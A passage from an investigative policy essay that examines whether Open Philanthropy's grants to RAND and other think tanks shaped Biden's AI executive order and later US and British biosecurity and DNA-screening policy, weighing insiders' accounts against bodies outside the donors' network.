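RAND staff have also described their roles differently. A spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. This is compatible with Matheny's acknowledgement if he was speaking about colleagues' work, though as president he was responsible for it. Nevo said that neither he nor the Meselson Center, which he ran, was directly involved in the order or had known about it. He thought the center's work might have indirectly influenced parts of the order unrelated to security. He may have meant the biological provisions, since the center studied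 DNA screening and AI in biology.

If Nevo is right, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity money is less closely linked to the order's text than the size of the gifts suggests. Open Philanthropy helped fund Nevo's center, whose staff were the obvious people to draft rules on DNA screening, but they apparently didn't draft them. The scientist in Politico's account is almost certainly Alstott, who worked mainly on AI.

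The dates do not suggest that Open Philanthropy's money caused RAND's leaders to worry about AI and synthetic biology. Matheny told Congress on 28 February 2023 that advances in the two fields were significant threats to national security (*RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2023), and Open Philanthropy made its first discretionary gift to RAND that April. He could have expected the gift when he testified, but his long career in both fields is a simpler explanation for his concern. The money may still have paid for staff time to turn that concern into detailed proposals.

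RAND also had access to officials independently of Open Philanthropy. It had advised the government for 75 years and managed four federally funded research centres. Alstott and Matheny had both recently worked in the White House. Nevo complained that Politico had made ordinary work sound like a conspiracy, since giving research and analysis to policymakers is "literally what we do". Giving advice is ordinary work for RAND, but it is reasonable for the public to ask who pays for that advice when one donor has given the institution tens of millions of dollars within a year.

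After the order, Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which Cruz's letter says Alstott directed. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to fund more policy work from his team.

### The House Science Committee and NIST

The first objection from Congress concerned money the government might give RAND. Biden had given much of the work on AI standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which planned to fund outside research through its new AI Safety Institute. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director about those plans.

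As Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported, the House members complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by expert criticism. They worried that NIST might pay for tests that did not measure what they were meant to, or for research that companies kept secret. They asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would award the money.

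The letter did not name RAND as a recipient. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified RAND as one of the groups that NIST intended to fund, citing two unnamed people, one of them an employee of a large technology company. A footnote in the letter criticized a RAND report on AI and biosecurity for not having gone through academic peer review. RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick replied that the committee had misrepresented the think tank, according to a later version of the article, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023).

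The complaint about self-reference applies fairly well to Alstott's testimony, which cited only his own organization's president, but less well to the controlled experiment that RAND published the following month. This inquiry deserves more weight than Cruz's because members of both parties signed the letter and objected to the quality of the research, not the researchers' politics.

It is unclear whether NIST ever gave RAND the money. In September 2024, NIST announced a $6 million award to Carnegie Mellon University for research on testing AI. Nothing connects that award to the earlier plan, so it does not show that the committee's letter led NIST to change its plan.

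### Cruz's letter to RAND

Cruz wanted RAND to explain its part in the drafting, identify the staff who worked on it and list its federal funding for work on AI and misinformation. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). He gave RAND two weeks to respond, but as the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats then controlled, he could not compel it to answer on his own.

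In much of the letter, Cruz misdescribes the people and policies he attacks. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, and he wrote that Matheny was one of Anthropic's five trustees nine months after Matheny had given up the seat. He also cited Tasha McCauley, a part-time RAND scientist and former OpenAI director, as evidence that RAND was close to OpenAI, although she had left OpenAI's board after helping to dismiss its chief executive.

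Cruz was also wrong to describe Section 4 as a plan to control speech. Most of it concerns weapons, cyberattacks, computing and DNA. Under the part closest to speech, officials had to study ways of labelling AI-generated material and issue guidance for labelling the government's own content. Cruz had a slightly better argument about the definition of red-teaming, which covers "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as dangerous ones. Someone who distrusted the administration could reasonably have worried about who would decide which outputs were harmful.

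The letter would have been stronger without these claims. RAND had helped write rules on subjects that mattered greatly to one of its donors, and Cruz's request for the names and outside pay of those involved was a sensible way to investigate that.

### What the government carried out

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, told Levy (2024) in *Meet the Woman Who Showed President Biden ChatGPT* that officials had met all the 90-day deadlines. She was describing her own administration's record, and meeting a deadline does not show how useful the reports were.

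After the order, NIST set up the AI Safety Institute, which published draft guidance on testing models in July 2024 and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), the agreements would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. This was closer to Alstott's independent assessment than anything Section 4 of the order required. But the agreements covered only two companies, and access did not give the institute the power to block a release.

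The order set a slower timetable for the DNA screening rule that Alstott and many biosecurity groups had wanted. The White House science office had 180 days to write the framework, and agencies then had another 180 days to make it a condition of their research grants. If they had used all the time allowed, the condition would have begun in late October 2024, about three months before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration objected to the order's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for companies, according to Fortune (2025).

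### Whether the order would have been different without RAND

Matheny's acknowledgement and the similarities between the texts are good evidence that RAND had access to the order's drafters and that the drafters adopted some of its advice. This evidence does not show that the drafters would have decided otherwise without RAND. Officials often ask for help with a policy they have already chosen, and an adviser who knows what they want may recommend it.

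Biden's staff had also heard warnings about AI from others. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work on AI strategy, was already wondering in the spring of 2023 whether the public was worried enough, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. He invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues to the White House. In July, the administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned senators about AI and biological weapons after what he said were six months of work with biosecurity experts, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Amodei had close ties to Open Philanthropy, so his warning was not independent of the donors, but it reached the Senate two months before Alstott's.

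Some order covering testing and biological weapons therefore seems likely even without RAND. RAND could more plausibly have changed the details, such as the computing thresholds or the requirement that owners report their computing clusters. It could also have sped up the drafting, which would have mattered to an administration with little more than a year left in office.

Dated drafts would help to settle this. If a White House draft from before RAND's involvement already had the 10²⁶ threshold and the duty to report clusters, RAND probably did little more than refine them. If those provisions first appeared in a RAND document, its influence on them would be hard to deny. Drafts kept by the president's own staff are presidential records, which the public generally cannot request until five years after a president leaves office. For Biden's, that means January 2030, and the law allows a former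 president to keep confidential advice closed for longer.

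## What people inside the organizations say

The White House drafts are still not public, but people who worked at the funded organizations can describe how the money affected those organizations. The most specific complaint comes from Nancy Connell, a microbiologist who spent about three years at the Johns Hopkins centre.

### Nancy Connell and the Johns Hopkins centre

In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Connell said her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophic biological risks, even if that meant ignoring other subjects. She said there was an emphasis "on how issues could be characterized as catastrophic", and that the explicit purpose was to secure future grants from Open Philanthropy.

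If she is right, managers at the centre anticipated what the donor would like and told their staff. She did not accuse anyone of changing a finding. The reporter quoted only her remark about emphasis and paraphrased what she said about pressure and motive. Her superiors may have put it more mildly.

Nancy Connell worked at the centre from 2018 to 2021, according to her biography (*Nancy Connell*) from IAP, an international network of science academies. She was a senior scientist there and a tenured professor at Johns Hopkins, after 26 years at Rutgers. She was probably senior enough to hear managers discuss grants, and tenure gave her some protection if she disagreed with them.

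The dates also fit her account. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in September 2019, so Connell was at the centre when its managers had the most reason to think about what the donor would fund next.

But she arrived after the first grants, so she could not see from the inside what the centre's priorities had been without them. She also called effective altruism a "cult" and said its members tend to go by three initials. That opinion might lead her to remember ordinary grant-seeking as pressure, but the pressure could also have caused the opinion. Her biography lists the intersection of AI and the life sciences among her interests, so she does not dismiss the whole subject.

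The centre's spokesperson replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016. The spokesperson also said the centre's work was "not directed toward existential threats" and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on risks at that level.

The centre's publications support the claim about earlier work and show that its staff were interested in very large outbreaks before Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy's sources for that grant included a 1999 paper by Tom Inglesby of the centre and colleagues, and Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise that came before Atlantic Storm. In 2015 Inglesby and David Relman wrote about the risk of bioterrorism and about pathogens that could cause pandemics.

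An organized programme on the most extreme risks, for which the centre coined the term "global catastrophic biological risk", began after 2016. This is compatible with Connell's complaint, which was partly about how staff described their work. Researchers could describe a study of a smallpox attack as work on catastrophic risk without changing it much, but a study of ordinary hospital infections would be harder to describe that way.

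The centre's earlier work therefore does not rebut Connell's account of what managers told their staff between 2018 and 2021. In the remarks Politico published, the spokesperson did not deny that the centre had chosen its emphasis with future grants in mind.

The spokesperson's statement about existential threats does not address her point either, because she said "catastrophic". The donor also uses "catastrophic" in a sense closer to "existential" than the centre does. In the 2018 talk published by EA Global, Open Philanthropy's programme officer described catastrophic biological risks as those that could "derail or destroy human civilization in the long-term". The centre's definition set a lower threshold. The spokesperson could truthfully say that the centre did not study existential threats, even though the donor was paying for the work partly because of them.

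The plans for the 2017 grant support part of Connell's account. The centre intended to drop some projects, and the researchers on them could well have felt pressure to change subject. But the centre planned to spend only about a third of the budget on catastrophic risks, so "ignoring other topics" can hardly have been a rule for the whole centre.

Her account is plausible, and better than most complaints about the donor because she names a place, a period and a motive. But it is one person's account of conversations that her superiors might remember differently. A second researcher from those years, or the centre's 2019 application to Open Philanthropy, could confirm or weaken it.

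### Researchers who would not give their names

In December 2023, Politico gave slightly different reasons for granting its sources anonymity. The biosecurity researcher who called the donors' network "an epic infiltration" wanted to avoid "blowback" from funders. Another, who worked on AI and biosecurity, was afraid of losing funding. Two biosecurity researchers feared retaliation from groups that fund their organizations. Readers cannot tell whether these are four different people.

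The two who feared retaliation said they had seen little or no evidence that current or future AI models would significantly raise biological risks. Money from the donors' network had evidently not changed their minds, though it did discourage them from speaking openly. If there are many such people, published reports make experts look more united than they are. For example, if three of a think tank's ten researchers doubt the threat and keep quiet while the other seven write about it, a congressional aide who reads all its reports would find no doubters.

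The reporter presumably knew who his sources were, so they probably held the jobs he described. Readers can't tell whether a source had competed with the donor's grantees for money or had a personal quarrel with them. The sources' fear also doesn't show that Open Philanthropy has ever punished a critic. But even a mistaken fear would keep people just as quiet, and it would be understandable because biosecurity has so few other funders.

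Readers can judge some of what they said without knowing their names. Their doubts about the evidence looked reasonable a month later, when RAND found no significant advantage from chatbots in an experiment. But the reliability of the claim that repetition was persuading lawmakers depends on the speaker's access to them, which readers cannot assess.

The number of sources is weak evidence of how common their view is, because the reporter, Brendan Bordelon, was writing about critics of the movement and would naturally have looked for some. In a Politico newsletter the same month, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, he told Schreckinger (2023) that it was difficult to get sceptics in Washington to go on record. He also said that, as he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attaches few conditions to its money beyond naming an area it would like the grantee to focus on.

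Bordelon's description is second-hand, but he had spent months interviewing people on both sides, and it fits the grant records. He thought such funding could still produce an "echo chamber" in which think tanks all call existential risk from AI the most important problem.

### Dissent at RAND

At a staff meeting in October 2023, the month of the executive order that RAND helped draft, RAND employees raised concerns about its work on AI. Bordelon obtained audio of the meeting. According to Schreckinger, some employees worried that since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruists' ideas into policy.

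A recording is in some ways better evidence than an interview, because the employees were talking to colleagues rather than to a reporter, and nobody has to rely on their memory. But they were expressing a worry about the institution, which is weaker evidence than an analyst's account of a manager altering a report. Their remarks also don't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

The meeting is also evidence that RAND staff could question the donor's role in front of colleagues. The leak makes this less reassuring, because its source may have thought that complaining internally would achieve nothing.

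Marek Posard, a RAND sociologist, thought neither effective altruism nor its opponents were helpful to policy. In December 2023 he argued in the financial magazine Barron's that their philosophical debates were a "distraction" for AI policy. In a VentureBeat interview the following month, he defended RAND, calling diversity of thought its "secret sauce" and inviting anyone to try pushing an ideological agenda there, "because it is not set up to do that".

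His article is good evidence that RAND staff could criticize the movement under their own names, even in the month when the press was attacking RAND's ties to it. But he objected to a philosophy and did not dispute that AI could help people make biological weapons. As a military sociologist, he may also have had little to do with the programmes Open Philanthropy funded. Public criticism from a biologist whose job depended on the $14 million biosecurity gift would be stronger evidence of RAND's independence.

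Other RAND researchers have disagreed with the donor's priorities since then. RAND's 2024 newsletter *Is AI an Existential Risk?* reported on a panel of five RAND experts. Benjamin Boudreaux was concerned about harms that build up gradually, as with climate change, and Jonathan Welburn was concerned about inequality. After months of criticism, RAND had a reason to publicize this disagreement, but it could do so only because its staff did not all think alike.

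In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, another RAND scientist described pandemics and nuclear war as "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". The scientist was openly disagreeing with people who expect AI to cause extinction, but not challenging the donor's biosecurity programme. RAND staff have expressed doubts about extinction more freely in public than doubts about biological weapons, although RAND published a null result on chatbots.

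In his September 2024 letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Senator Ted Cruz encouraged people who knew about RAND's role in the order to write to a Republican whistleblower address. That could help employees who were afraid to complain to their managers. But it would be a poor way to learn what RAND staff think in general, because those who saw nothing wrong had little reason to contact a senator who had already accused RAND of helping with censorship.

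### People who left, and people who deny influence

Émile Torres, a philosopher who left effective altruism about five years before speaking to Politico, remembered many conversations in the movement about how to make officials take existential risk seriously. The donors had never hidden their own ambition to do so. Torres thought the movement had been "enormously successful" in Washington, but admitted to no longer being in touch with what went on behind the scenes.

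Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of technical systems at Delft University of Technology, first met effective altruists as a student at Berkeley. He said money from technology billionaires greatly sped up the spread of the movement's ideas there. He gave the example of the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2016 and another $11 million later. Dobbe no longer describes his own work as "AI safety", which he calls "a tainted word now".

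His decision suggests that a field can also become more uniform when critics stop using its name, even if nobody changes their mind. Similarly, a biosecurity researcher who disliked the emphasis on catastrophe could move to a public health department, and a later survey of biosecurity think tanks would miss them.

Ben Buchanan, who went from CSET to the White House and has been accused of serving the donors' interests, told the Washington Examiner in 2026 that he had worked for his "entire career" to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. If so, he already held these aims when Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019. His statement is weak evidence on its own, because an official in his position would be unlikely to say that a donor had changed his mind, and might not know if one had.

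### Studies of the AI-safety field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI-safety community as a whole in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an approach that can avoid some of the problems of relying on a few witnesses. An epistemic culture is the habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The researchers traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then examined how these ideas develop and spread through careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

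*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes itself as an ethnography, a close description of a group's practices, based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to its summary, close networks and shared jargon help the community it studied gain influence, and members rely heavily on trust and reputation. A relatively small group has an outsized effect on policy, according to the summary, and its members risk all thinking alike. The paper proposes a code of research conduct as a remedy, so its summary naturally stresses the problems the code is meant to solve.

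These findings make it harder to distinguish selection from influence. Careers advice and prizes can reach students long before they apply to a think tank. If a donor later funds that think tank and the staff already share the donor's views, this looks like selection. But if the same donor had also paid for the advice and prizes, it would have helped create that agreement. Ruling this out would require knowing what the staff thought before they encountered the movement, not only before their employer's first grant.

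Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, made a similar point about careers when it announced Ahmed's talk on the research, which was then in progress. It said that members of the community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations, which ensures that they continue to have a say in debates about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues described this community in detail but chose not to explore parallel ones in depth, so their study cannot show whether AI-safety researchers depend on reputation and jargon more than other specialists do. It also provides little evidence about Connell's complaint, because biosecurity had its own institutions well before these donors arrived.

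A confidential survey could test her complaint more directly by asking biosecurity researchers whether they had ever dropped a subject, or described it as more catastrophic than they thought it was, to please a funder. The survey would need to include researchers funded by government grants. If their answers matched those of Open Philanthropy's grantees, the problem would be dependence on grants in general rather than on this donor in particular.

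Interviews can also show disagreement that a study of forums and papers might miss. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 semi-structured interviews with AI-safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is AI systems taking control, but there was more opposition to such views than expected. Some also criticized their own community as insular and lacking independent thought.

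Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and the interviews were about AI, not biosecurity or donors. They show that people can belong to the community without agreeing on how AI will go wrong. But experts can disagree about that and still all think AI deserves more of the donors' money than other problems do.

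## Whether bodies outside the network reached the same view

Bodies that Open Philanthropy did not fund offer a rough comparison for judging what officials would have believed if it had never made a grant. People inside the funded organizations can describe pressure, but they can't say what would have happened without the grants. Some of the unfunded bodies have no known link to the donors, while others share advisers or staff with the grantees. The date of each body's position matters as much as its links, because by 2024 almost anyone working on the subject could have read what the grantees had written.

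### A Swiss conference and a drug company

In 2014 the Swiss government started a conference series, Spiez Convergence, on how advances in chemistry and biology might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for protection against such weapons, organizes the series with a security studies centre at ETH Zurich. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) says that an invitation to speak often prompts researchers to consider how someone could misuse their work.

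Fabio Urbina and colleagues' 2022 paper on drug-discovery AI came out of work for the 2021 conference. Urbina's employer, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used AI to look for medicines, and its researchers adapted the software for the conference to look for toxic chemicals instead. The software proposed the nerve agent VX and thousands of similar structures that it predicted would be more toxic.

The paper has no known link to Open Philanthropy. The company had developed its machine-learning software with grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The paper's co-authors included Cédric Invernizzi, who worked at Spiez Laboratory, and Filippa Lentzos, who has criticized Open Philanthropy's effect on her field. According to Hendrix, in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, Lentzos had already warned in December 2020 that new technology might make possible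 biological weapons aimed at particular groups of people.

The team also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Lentzos hoped the work would be a "springboard for policy development". So the office that later wrote President Biden's DNA-screening framework had heard about AI and weapons from people outside the donors' network, which is good evidence that the donors did not create the whole concern.

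The paper is weaker evidence about pandemics because it was about chemicals. Brackmann and colleagues, who included Invernizzi, also warned against exaggerating the result. They argued that making a familiar chemical weapon would be easier than working out how to make a new one, since chemists have partly published the methods for familiar ones. They recalled that experts had once feared 3D printing would help people make such weapons, but its capabilities had not developed as expected. They wanted governments and scientists to keep watching the technology, but did not ask for limits on AI models.

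### Government work before the donors

Governments and scientists worried about the misuse of biology long before Open Philanthropy existed. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004. The council extended the term "dual use", which had meant technology with both civilian and military purposes, to the life sciences. The National Academies, which included the council, published a framework for judging the risks of synthetic biology in 2018.

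DNA screening is almost as old. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the middle of that decade, private groups had written screening software for DNA companies. RAND hosts this history on its website, but the dates are the same whatever one thinks of RAND's donors.

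Britain published its first Biological Security Strategy in 2018. It covered pandemics, resistance to antibiotics, and attacks by terrorists or states, according to HSToday's *UK to Launch ‘Biothreats Radar’*.

This older work was mostly about biotechnology, so it doesn't show that officials would have started worrying about chatbots in 2023 on their own. But people who had already considered how gene synthesis might help an attacker would probably have asked the same about a chatbot that could explain biology. Without the donors, they might have asked later or had fewer staff to look for an answer.

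Mark Beall, who helped to set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that defence officials were working on AI risks before effective altruists arrived in Washington. He told VentureBeat that the department had established a policy on responsible AI and "invested heavily in AI safety". He is a credible witness to that, so the donors probably did not introduce the Pentagon to AI safety. But he was describing work on AI in general, not on biological weapons.

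VentureBeat's other interviews in January 2024 show that outsiders who thought about AI risk did not all have the same fears. Ian Bremmer's consultancy, Eurasia Group, had just ranked "ungoverned AI" fourth among the year's geopolitical risks, and Bremmer was mainly worried about election disinformation. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, did not think language models were an existential threat. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs doubted that bad actors depended much on obtaining a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Frosst and Shoham had products to sell, which gave them a reason to play down the danger, but Bremmer had no obvious reason to do so.

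### The National Academies' report

Biden's order requested a National Academies study of AI and biology. The Academies released the resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025. A committee of 12 wrote it, and the Defense Department paid for it.

Some of the people involved had links to the donors' grantees. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins sat on the committee, and Greg McKelvey of RAND was one of nine outside reviewers. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Sean Ekins, a co-author of the Urbina paper, both spoke at the first meeting. Critics of Open Philanthropy also took part. Lentzos was another reviewer, and the study staff included Nancy Connell. No single group seems to have controlled the report.

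The committee was more cautious than many of the grantees had been in 2023. It considered three ways someone might misuse biological design tools and reached a different judgement on each.

- Existing tools could redesign toxins, some of which might get past DNA screening. But the harm would probably be local, since toxins don't cause epidemics.
- The tools might predict a few features related to how severe a disease is. They could not reliably model how to make an existing pathogen worse, partly because too little data existed to train them.
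- No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so.

Even a good design would still have to be made into a physical organism, and the committee thought AI did not necessarily make that step easier. The Swiss officials were similarly cautious. In both cases, experts thought AI could already help cause harm through a toxic substance, while the pandemic that most concerned Open Philanthropy remained a future possibility.

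The committee left that possibility open and recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials watch for particular advances and assess the risk when one occurs. For example, if someone collected good data linking viral sequences to disease severity, officials would test whether AI models could use it to design something dangerous. The committee also called DNA screening an important checkpoint and wanted more research to improve it. At the same time, it asked the government to keep funding research on infectious agents and to build public biological datasets for AI, which advocates of strict controls might find worrying.

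Alexander Titus, a member of the committee, wrote in his newsletter, The Connected Ideas Project, that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian".

The committee concentrated on biological design tools, so its report is of little use in judging whether chatbots help beginners. Its findings also date from early 2025, and its statement about designing viruses may already be out of date. In October 2026, Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* mentioned a Californian laboratory that claimed to have created a virus with AI and given it to a patient. That virus infects bacteria, so it is not a direct step towards a pandemic.

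Biden's staff chose the committee's subject, and RAND advised on the order. The committee still reached its own conclusion, so its report is better evidence than a simple endorsement would have been.

### Security assessments in Washington and London

Biden's order had also asked the Department of Homeland Security for an assessment. Because the president had told the department to look for a danger, a warning from it would not show that it had discovered the danger independently. Its assessment would be more useful for any information it added that think tanks could not have supplied, such as intelligence about people who had tried to use AI in this way.

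The Congressional Research Service, a non-partisan body that works for Congress, has remained guarded. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), an update from November, describes AI's possible uses in weapons but notes that AI-generated designs might not work and "may not actually present biosafety or biosecurity risks". It sets out options for Congress without recommending one.

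British ministers have been less guarded. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025), a minister warned that hostile states and groups could exploit engineering biology. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) update noted that biological risks regularly top the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies. Neither statement is specifically about AI, and the UK has its own reasons to rank pandemics highly after going through COVID-19.

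The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list reducing the risk that people use AI to develop biological weapons among the strategy's successes. By then, officials had been in contact with the network for years. Cabinet Office staff had joined the Johns Hopkins meeting in November 2023, and Open Philanthropy had funded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Britain's concern about biological attack clearly predates this contact, but it is much harder to tell whether its concern about AI does.

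### What the Trump administration kept

President Trump's officials had good political reasons to discard anything they associated with Open Philanthropy. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and allies such as Senator Ted Cruz had attacked the network behind it. If concern in Washington had depended on the donors' friends in the Biden White House, it should have faded when they left.

Interest in DNA screening continued under Trump. In May 2025 he signed an order on the safety of biological research that required agencies to revise or replace Biden's screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reports that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also included screening. ARI advocates for a screening law, so it had an incentive to find signs of support, but it found them in places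 where effective altruists are not popular, including the conservative "America First Agenda".

The White House issued its own screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it is stricter than Biden's. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a system that NIST has verified. Laboratory machines that print DNA will have to block jobs that no such system has authorized. Researchers who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. Private buyers are exempt, as they were under Biden.

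RAND's Jeff Alstott had suggested screening from the same length in 2023, but only as an example, and the number may have come into the policy from another source. The wording of Trump's 2025 order is better evidence of continuity. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, quoted the order's request for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. The same three adjectives appear in the announcement of the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which Biden's science office, OSTP, published under his AI order. Trump's staff may have agreed with Biden's policy, but they evidently adapted it rather than arriving at it separately.

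They also had a different reason for wanting tighter rules. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, defended the administration's July 2026 policy on high-risk research by arguing that some experiments are too risky to pursue, specifically "dangerous gain-of-function research", which can make pathogens more harmful or more infectious. The policy also addresses AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But someone who fears laboratory accidents can favour strict biosecurity rules without holding any view on chatbots.

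The rules for AI developers fared much worse. Biden's reporting requirements, including the one for models trained on biological data, ended when his order was revoked. The 2026 research policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country or other entity of concern. The Congressional Research Service noted that the screening policy applies to DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily to AI developers.

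In May 2026 Trump almost signed an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. The immediate reason for the order was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, not biology. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Trump postponed it indefinitely after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing. Wealthy people with a different view of AI could evidently also influence policy, without funding a think tank.

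The contrast between DNA and AI policy suggests that DNA screening has support well beyond the donors' network, while rules for AI developers depended more on who was in office. But the policies also faced different opposition, since large DNA companies already screened their orders and wanted competitors to be required to do the same, whereas some of the most powerful people in technology opposed AI rules. Screening might therefore have survived even if officials believed in it no more strongly than in testing AI models.

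### Who advised Trump's officials

The network kept a presence in Washington after January 2025. The day after the screening policy came out, staff at Sentinel Bio, one of the allied donors, thanked "champions inside and outside of government" for it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) also announced in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that Sentinel had hired Tessa Alexanian to run its DNA programme. They described her as a key adviser on several major policy efforts in the field but did not say that this policy was one of them. NTI had interviewed her for its 2023 report.

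Other advice came from groups less closely tied to the network. EBRC, whose members come from universities, companies and government, sent its views to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). ARI had done so in July 2025, in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*. Five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress had signed a letter asking for mandatory screening.

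In June 2026 a much larger group signed an open letter calling for a law to require screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, helped organize the letter. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included Nobel laureates, national security experts, DNA manufacturers, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Such a law is easier for AI companies to support because others would have to comply with it.

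Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributed the policy's momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and recent biosecurity incidents. She works at the Johns Hopkins centre, so she had little reason to name donors as another cause. But she warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to govern it.

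Gronvall, who is also at Johns Hopkins, considered screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wanted more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. She also worried that people can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more. According to the government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the companies' share is mostly credit for using their systems, along with access to their most capable models and some technical help, so its value depends on the prices the companies set.

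The public contribution alone, about $134 million, is more than the roughly $93 million that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme gave Johns Hopkins, NTI, CSET and RAND between 2017 and 2023. A government that commits that much money presumably takes the risk seriously. But Alexander Berger argued in 2014 that private grants could influence much larger public budgets, so the lab could equally be a sign that the donors' strategy worked.

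The companies' involvement in the lab makes it less useful as a source of outside opinion. Matt Clifford, who advised the prime minister on AI until June 2025, now leads Anthropic's international affairs and praised the lab on the company's behalf (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The government also intends to seek philanthropic funding for the lab, so the same donors may eventually help pay for it.

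The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks early and speeding up vaccines and treatments. A separate £65 million will go to surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. All of this would be useful in a natural pandemic, so ministers could consider the spending worthwhile without accepting the most alarming claims about AI.

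### How much later agreement is worth

The table sorts the main bodies by their links to the donors, with NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre included for comparison.

| Body | Link to the donors | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina and colleagues | None known | AI can design toxic chemicals | 2022 |
| Spiez Laboratory staff | None known | Watch the risk but keep it in proportion | September 2022 |
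| Eurasia Group | None known | AI is a major risk, mainly through disinformation | January 2024 |
| Congressional Research Service | None known | The biological risk is uncertain | November 2026 |
| National Academies | Some advisers and reviewers | Toxins now, with local harm; pandemic design not yet possible | March 2025 |
| British government | Meetings and a funded think tank | Biological risk is serious, and AI adds to it | 2025 and 2026 |
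| Trump administration | Probably some outside advisers | Screen DNA, with few duties for AI developers | May 2025 to November 2026 |
| NTI and Johns Hopkins | Funded | Test AI models for biological dangers before release | October and December 2023 |

Most of the bodies with no known link to the network were cautious or worried about something else, and the two governments that acted most firmly had been in contact with the network. This pattern would be harder for the network's defenders to explain if there were more cases. With so few cases, it may only show that officials who take a threat seriously seek out the people who study it.

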